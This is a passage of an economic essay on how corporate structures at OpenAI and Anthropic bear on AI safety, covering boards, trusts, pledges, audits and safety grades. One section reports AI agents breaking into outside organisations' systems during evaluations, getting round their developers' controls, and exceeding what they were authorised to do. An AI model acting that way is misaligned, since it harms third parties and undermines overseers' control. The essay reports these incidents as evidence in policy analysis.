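Khaleej Times also cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares offered by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in the index, so their demand is weak evidence about Anthropic's governance.

### Guardians at an ice cream company

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who were not appointed by those investors. They know of only three companies that took money from profit-seeking investors and gave guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit. Patagonia is not one of them because, although it has a mission, it has no outside investors. Neither is Novo Nordisk, because Fried and Reiter consider the aims of its controlling foundation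 to be close to those of its investors.

Ben & Jerry's was the first of the three. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that a group of independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. It then gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

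An economist in 2020 could have cited the arrangement's two decades of survival as only weak evidence that it worked, because it had not faced a serious dispute in that time. Ten years without a disaster are similarly weak evidence that an AI developer's arrangements work.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it moved its business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, kept control. Investors could lose their whole stake but earn no more than a fixed multiple of it, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

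In Fama and Jensen's terms, OpenAI's executives managed decisions, its nonprofit board controlled those decisions, and investors bore most of the risk of loss. This separated management from control, as their first hypothesis predicts, though three of the six directors in November 2023 also worked for OpenAI. But Fama and Jensen expected boards to serve the people whose money was at risk, whereas OpenAI's directors had a duty only to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone.

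On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety were at least part of the reason. Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the business, learned of the dismissal only moments before it was announced. When a senior manager protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, a director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

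Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned and he returned. On 22 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and all but one of them agreed to leave the board.

When 91 per cent of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the threat worked like a withdrawal from a mutual fund, which Fama and Jensen called a partial takeover. The employees would have taken their knowledge with them, and that was OpenAI's most valuable asset. The board kept its legal powers throughout, but their departure would have left it little to control.

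The competition that mattered here was for staff, and no firm closed. Fama expected the labour market to discipline managers, but here it constrained the directors who were trying to discipline one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its original commitments. Employees paid in shares have a financial reason to oppose directors who would put the company at risk. OpenAI's employees may also have thought that the board had treated Altman badly, and the letter doesn't show which motive mattered more.

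Fried and Reiter argue that Altman's dismissal backfired, because he stayed while safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left to start rival companies. This is less clear than they suggest, because both had signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

### What investors changed and what two states kept

At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced that it would remove the limit on investors' returns and that its nonprofit would give up control and become a shareholder. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the limit. OpenAI removed it, but the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it.

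OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and owns 26 per cent of it. On safety and security, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and a Foundation committee can veto the company's decisions.

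Competition for capital removed one of OpenAI's original restraints, but public officials preserved the other, nonprofit control. Because officials required it, its survival is not evidence that it costs the company little. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried says that OpenAI chose only to start as a nonprofit, and that everything afterwards was the best it could do within that constraint. If the terms made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to relax them.

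The new controls also depend on a small group of people. Nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so the same people usually approve a decision for the company and then consider whether the Foundation should object.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders could design their structure from the beginning. The company is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and can elect a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors it elects.

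*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust was designed to let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fried and Reiter call this override a "kill switch" and think it makes trustees less likely to ruin investors, but also less able to insist on safety.

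The stock-market listing changed who can restrain the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, which leaves public shareholders with at most 49.9 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The trustees now have more reason to worry about losing the support of founders and staff than about displeasing outside investors. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff may side with the chief executive in a dispute.

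| | Who manages decisions | Who controls decisions | Who holds the residual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Altman and other executives | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own successors | Investors and employees up to a limit, then the nonprofit |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Altman and other executives | A board that the Foundation appoints, with a Foundation veto on safety | The Foundation (26 per cent), Microsoft (27 per cent), other investors and present and former staff (47 per cent) |
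| Anthropic since its listing | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other executives | A board with a majority elected by the trust; the founders' vote normally decides the other seats | Public shareholders, business partners, staff and the founders, who own about 10 per cent |

Management and control overlap at Anthropic as well. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Daniela sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

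The fewer shares Anthropic's founders own, the less they lose when a safety measure reduces the company's value. If a measure reduced it by $1 billion, their 10 per cent stake would fall by $100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. After that, they would lose only $20 million from the same measure and would still have a majority of the votes. This would make it easier for them to put safety first, but by Jensen and Meckling's reasoning they would also lose less by wasting shareholders' money.

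Shareholders have few other ways to discipline them. Nobody can take over the company without the founders' consent. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the board will then split into three classes with staggered three-year terms, which also makes a takeover harder.

Investors bought the shares anyway, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. They may have thought the structure harmful but wanted the shares enough to accept it, and would perhaps have paid more for ordinary voting rights. Lichtenberg also cites data collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control might have caused this difference,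 but founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to insist on keeping control.

### Have other developers copied them?

If mission guardians gave a developer an advantage, we might expect new developers to adopt them. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati did not do so at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. However, two founders are a very small sample, and they could have avoided guardians because they had seen the structure nearly destroy OpenAI, even if companies with guardians usually do well.

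Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would protect the public, because competitors would take any profitable opportunity those companies gave up. This applies the selection argument to individual projects, since a developer that refuses a dangerous contract may survive but will lose the contract to a competitor.

A company's corporate form may matter less than who runs it. An article on LexBlog compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate controls but did not visibly resist, while Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk. The article attributes Anthropic's resistance to its leader's conviction rather than its corporate form. If that is right, competition between the two companies is partly competition between their leaders. The winner's corporate form may then survive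 because of its leader, even if the leader would have acted the same way under a different form.

### A pledge that depended on being ahead

Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

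The change removes the pledge when the leader is only slightly ahead, which is when the danger is greatest in the race models. Suppose a developer would lose almost nothing by pausing for three months if it were a year ahead, but would lose most of its customers if it were a month ahead. A promise to pause only when it is a year ahead requires little sacrifice.

Anthropic's managers changed the old pledge in response to their rivals, as Machlup's driver responds to changes in traffic. This was not selection in Alchian's sense, because keeping the pledge had not made Anthropic shrink, and no less scrupulous developer had taken its place. We cannot tell from the change of policy whether the managers were right that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, or whether they exaggerated that danger because the pledge was inconvenient.

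### Pauses and a shelved model

Later in 2026 both developers paused some of their training, which delayed their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

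In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after further incidents in which agents had got round its controls. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then relayed a report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the simplest pessimistic prediction, that competing developers will never slow down. But several motives could explain them. The victim and culprit of the Hugging Face attack were both known, so OpenAI could not easily leave others to bear the harm from another one. It could expect lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

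Publicity is a less obvious explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the faults had appeared in private tests. But a purely selfish company might have made the same choice. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, since a company that tells an agent to tidy one database may lose a lot of money if the agent deletes another. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, so the delay cost it less than it would have cost a developer with no other model to sell.

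A developer that gave up a profitable product whose harm would have fallen on strangers and been hard to trace would be stronger evidence of public-spirited restraint. To learn about selection, we would also need to know whether that developer then lost ground to competitors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly lost ground after its pauses. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. He considers this slow by Anthropic's standards, but mainly blames the quality of its recent models relative to competitors'. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated. Since both companies paused at around the same time, neither can be used as a comparison for the other.

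### Why ask rivals to slow down together?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

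A company might want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone. Suppose there are three equal developers. A month's pause costs a developer £1 billion if it pauses alone, because customers move to its rivals, but only £200 million if all three pause. Each developer that pauses reduces the expected loss from a disaster by £100 million for each of the three. A developer that pauses alone therefore gives up £1 billion to gain £100 million, whereas if all three pause, each gives up £200 million to gain £300 million.

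A company gives up less by accepting outside evaluators than by pausing, which helps to explain why it would accept them even if its rivals did not. Evaluators could also make a joint pause easier to sustain by confirming that no rival is training a new model in secret.

Under the proposal, companies that agree to develop products more slowly might also find it easier to keep prices high, and slowing the leaders might protect them from newcomers. The proposal also conflicts with Anthropic's commercial interests. Mowshowitz says that the company's filing presents AI systems that help build better AI systems as central to its plans, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build them. Companies list every serious risk in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the warning describes the pressure that an agreement would have to overcome.

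An agreement to slow down would also need to include the reluctant companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). If companies delay dangerous models anyway, they need no agreement for those cases, but they would still need one for cases where the danger falls mostly on other people.

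### What an audit law does to costs

Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 could change what competition rewards without requiring rivals to trust one another. If the careful developer's unit cost is 95 and the careless one's is 93, an audit that adds 1 to each raises them to 96 and 94, and the careless developer still wins. The law changes this outcome only if it raises the careless developer's costs by more. If the auditor finds that the careless developer has skipped important tests, and it must spend another 3 on them, its unit cost rises to 97, above the careful developer's 96.

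An audit report can also help an insurer identify careless developers, or help an injured person show in court that the company knew about a problem. Both need to see the findings, so if the law keeps audit reports secret, it is left to the regulator to act on them.

Audits also have weaknesses. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may be lenient to keep the work. Auditors can more easily check whether a company followed its written procedures than whether those procedures would prevent a rare disaster. And an audit may cost a small company almost as much as a large one. A £5 million audit would take 10% of a developer's revenue if it had sales of £50 million, but only 0.05% if it had sales of £10 billion. A law that required audits without exempting small developers could therefore favour a large careless company over a small careful one.

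### Safety grades and sales

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks independent experts to grade developers. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced systems.

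Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a relatively good grade is compatible with very fast growth. This doesn't show that safety caused the growth, because customers may have come for Claude's coding ability. Success may also help pay for safety, since a developer with more money can hire more researchers and publish more of the documents that graders look for. Even if grades and growth were unrelated, the fastest-growing of seven companies would have the best grade one time in seven.

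The grades also compare developers with one another, as competition does. Anthropic came first with a C+, like the runner in Alchian's example who wins a race in which everybody loafs. Following the same developers for several years would be more informative, because it could show whether those whose grades fall then gain customers from those whose grades rise.
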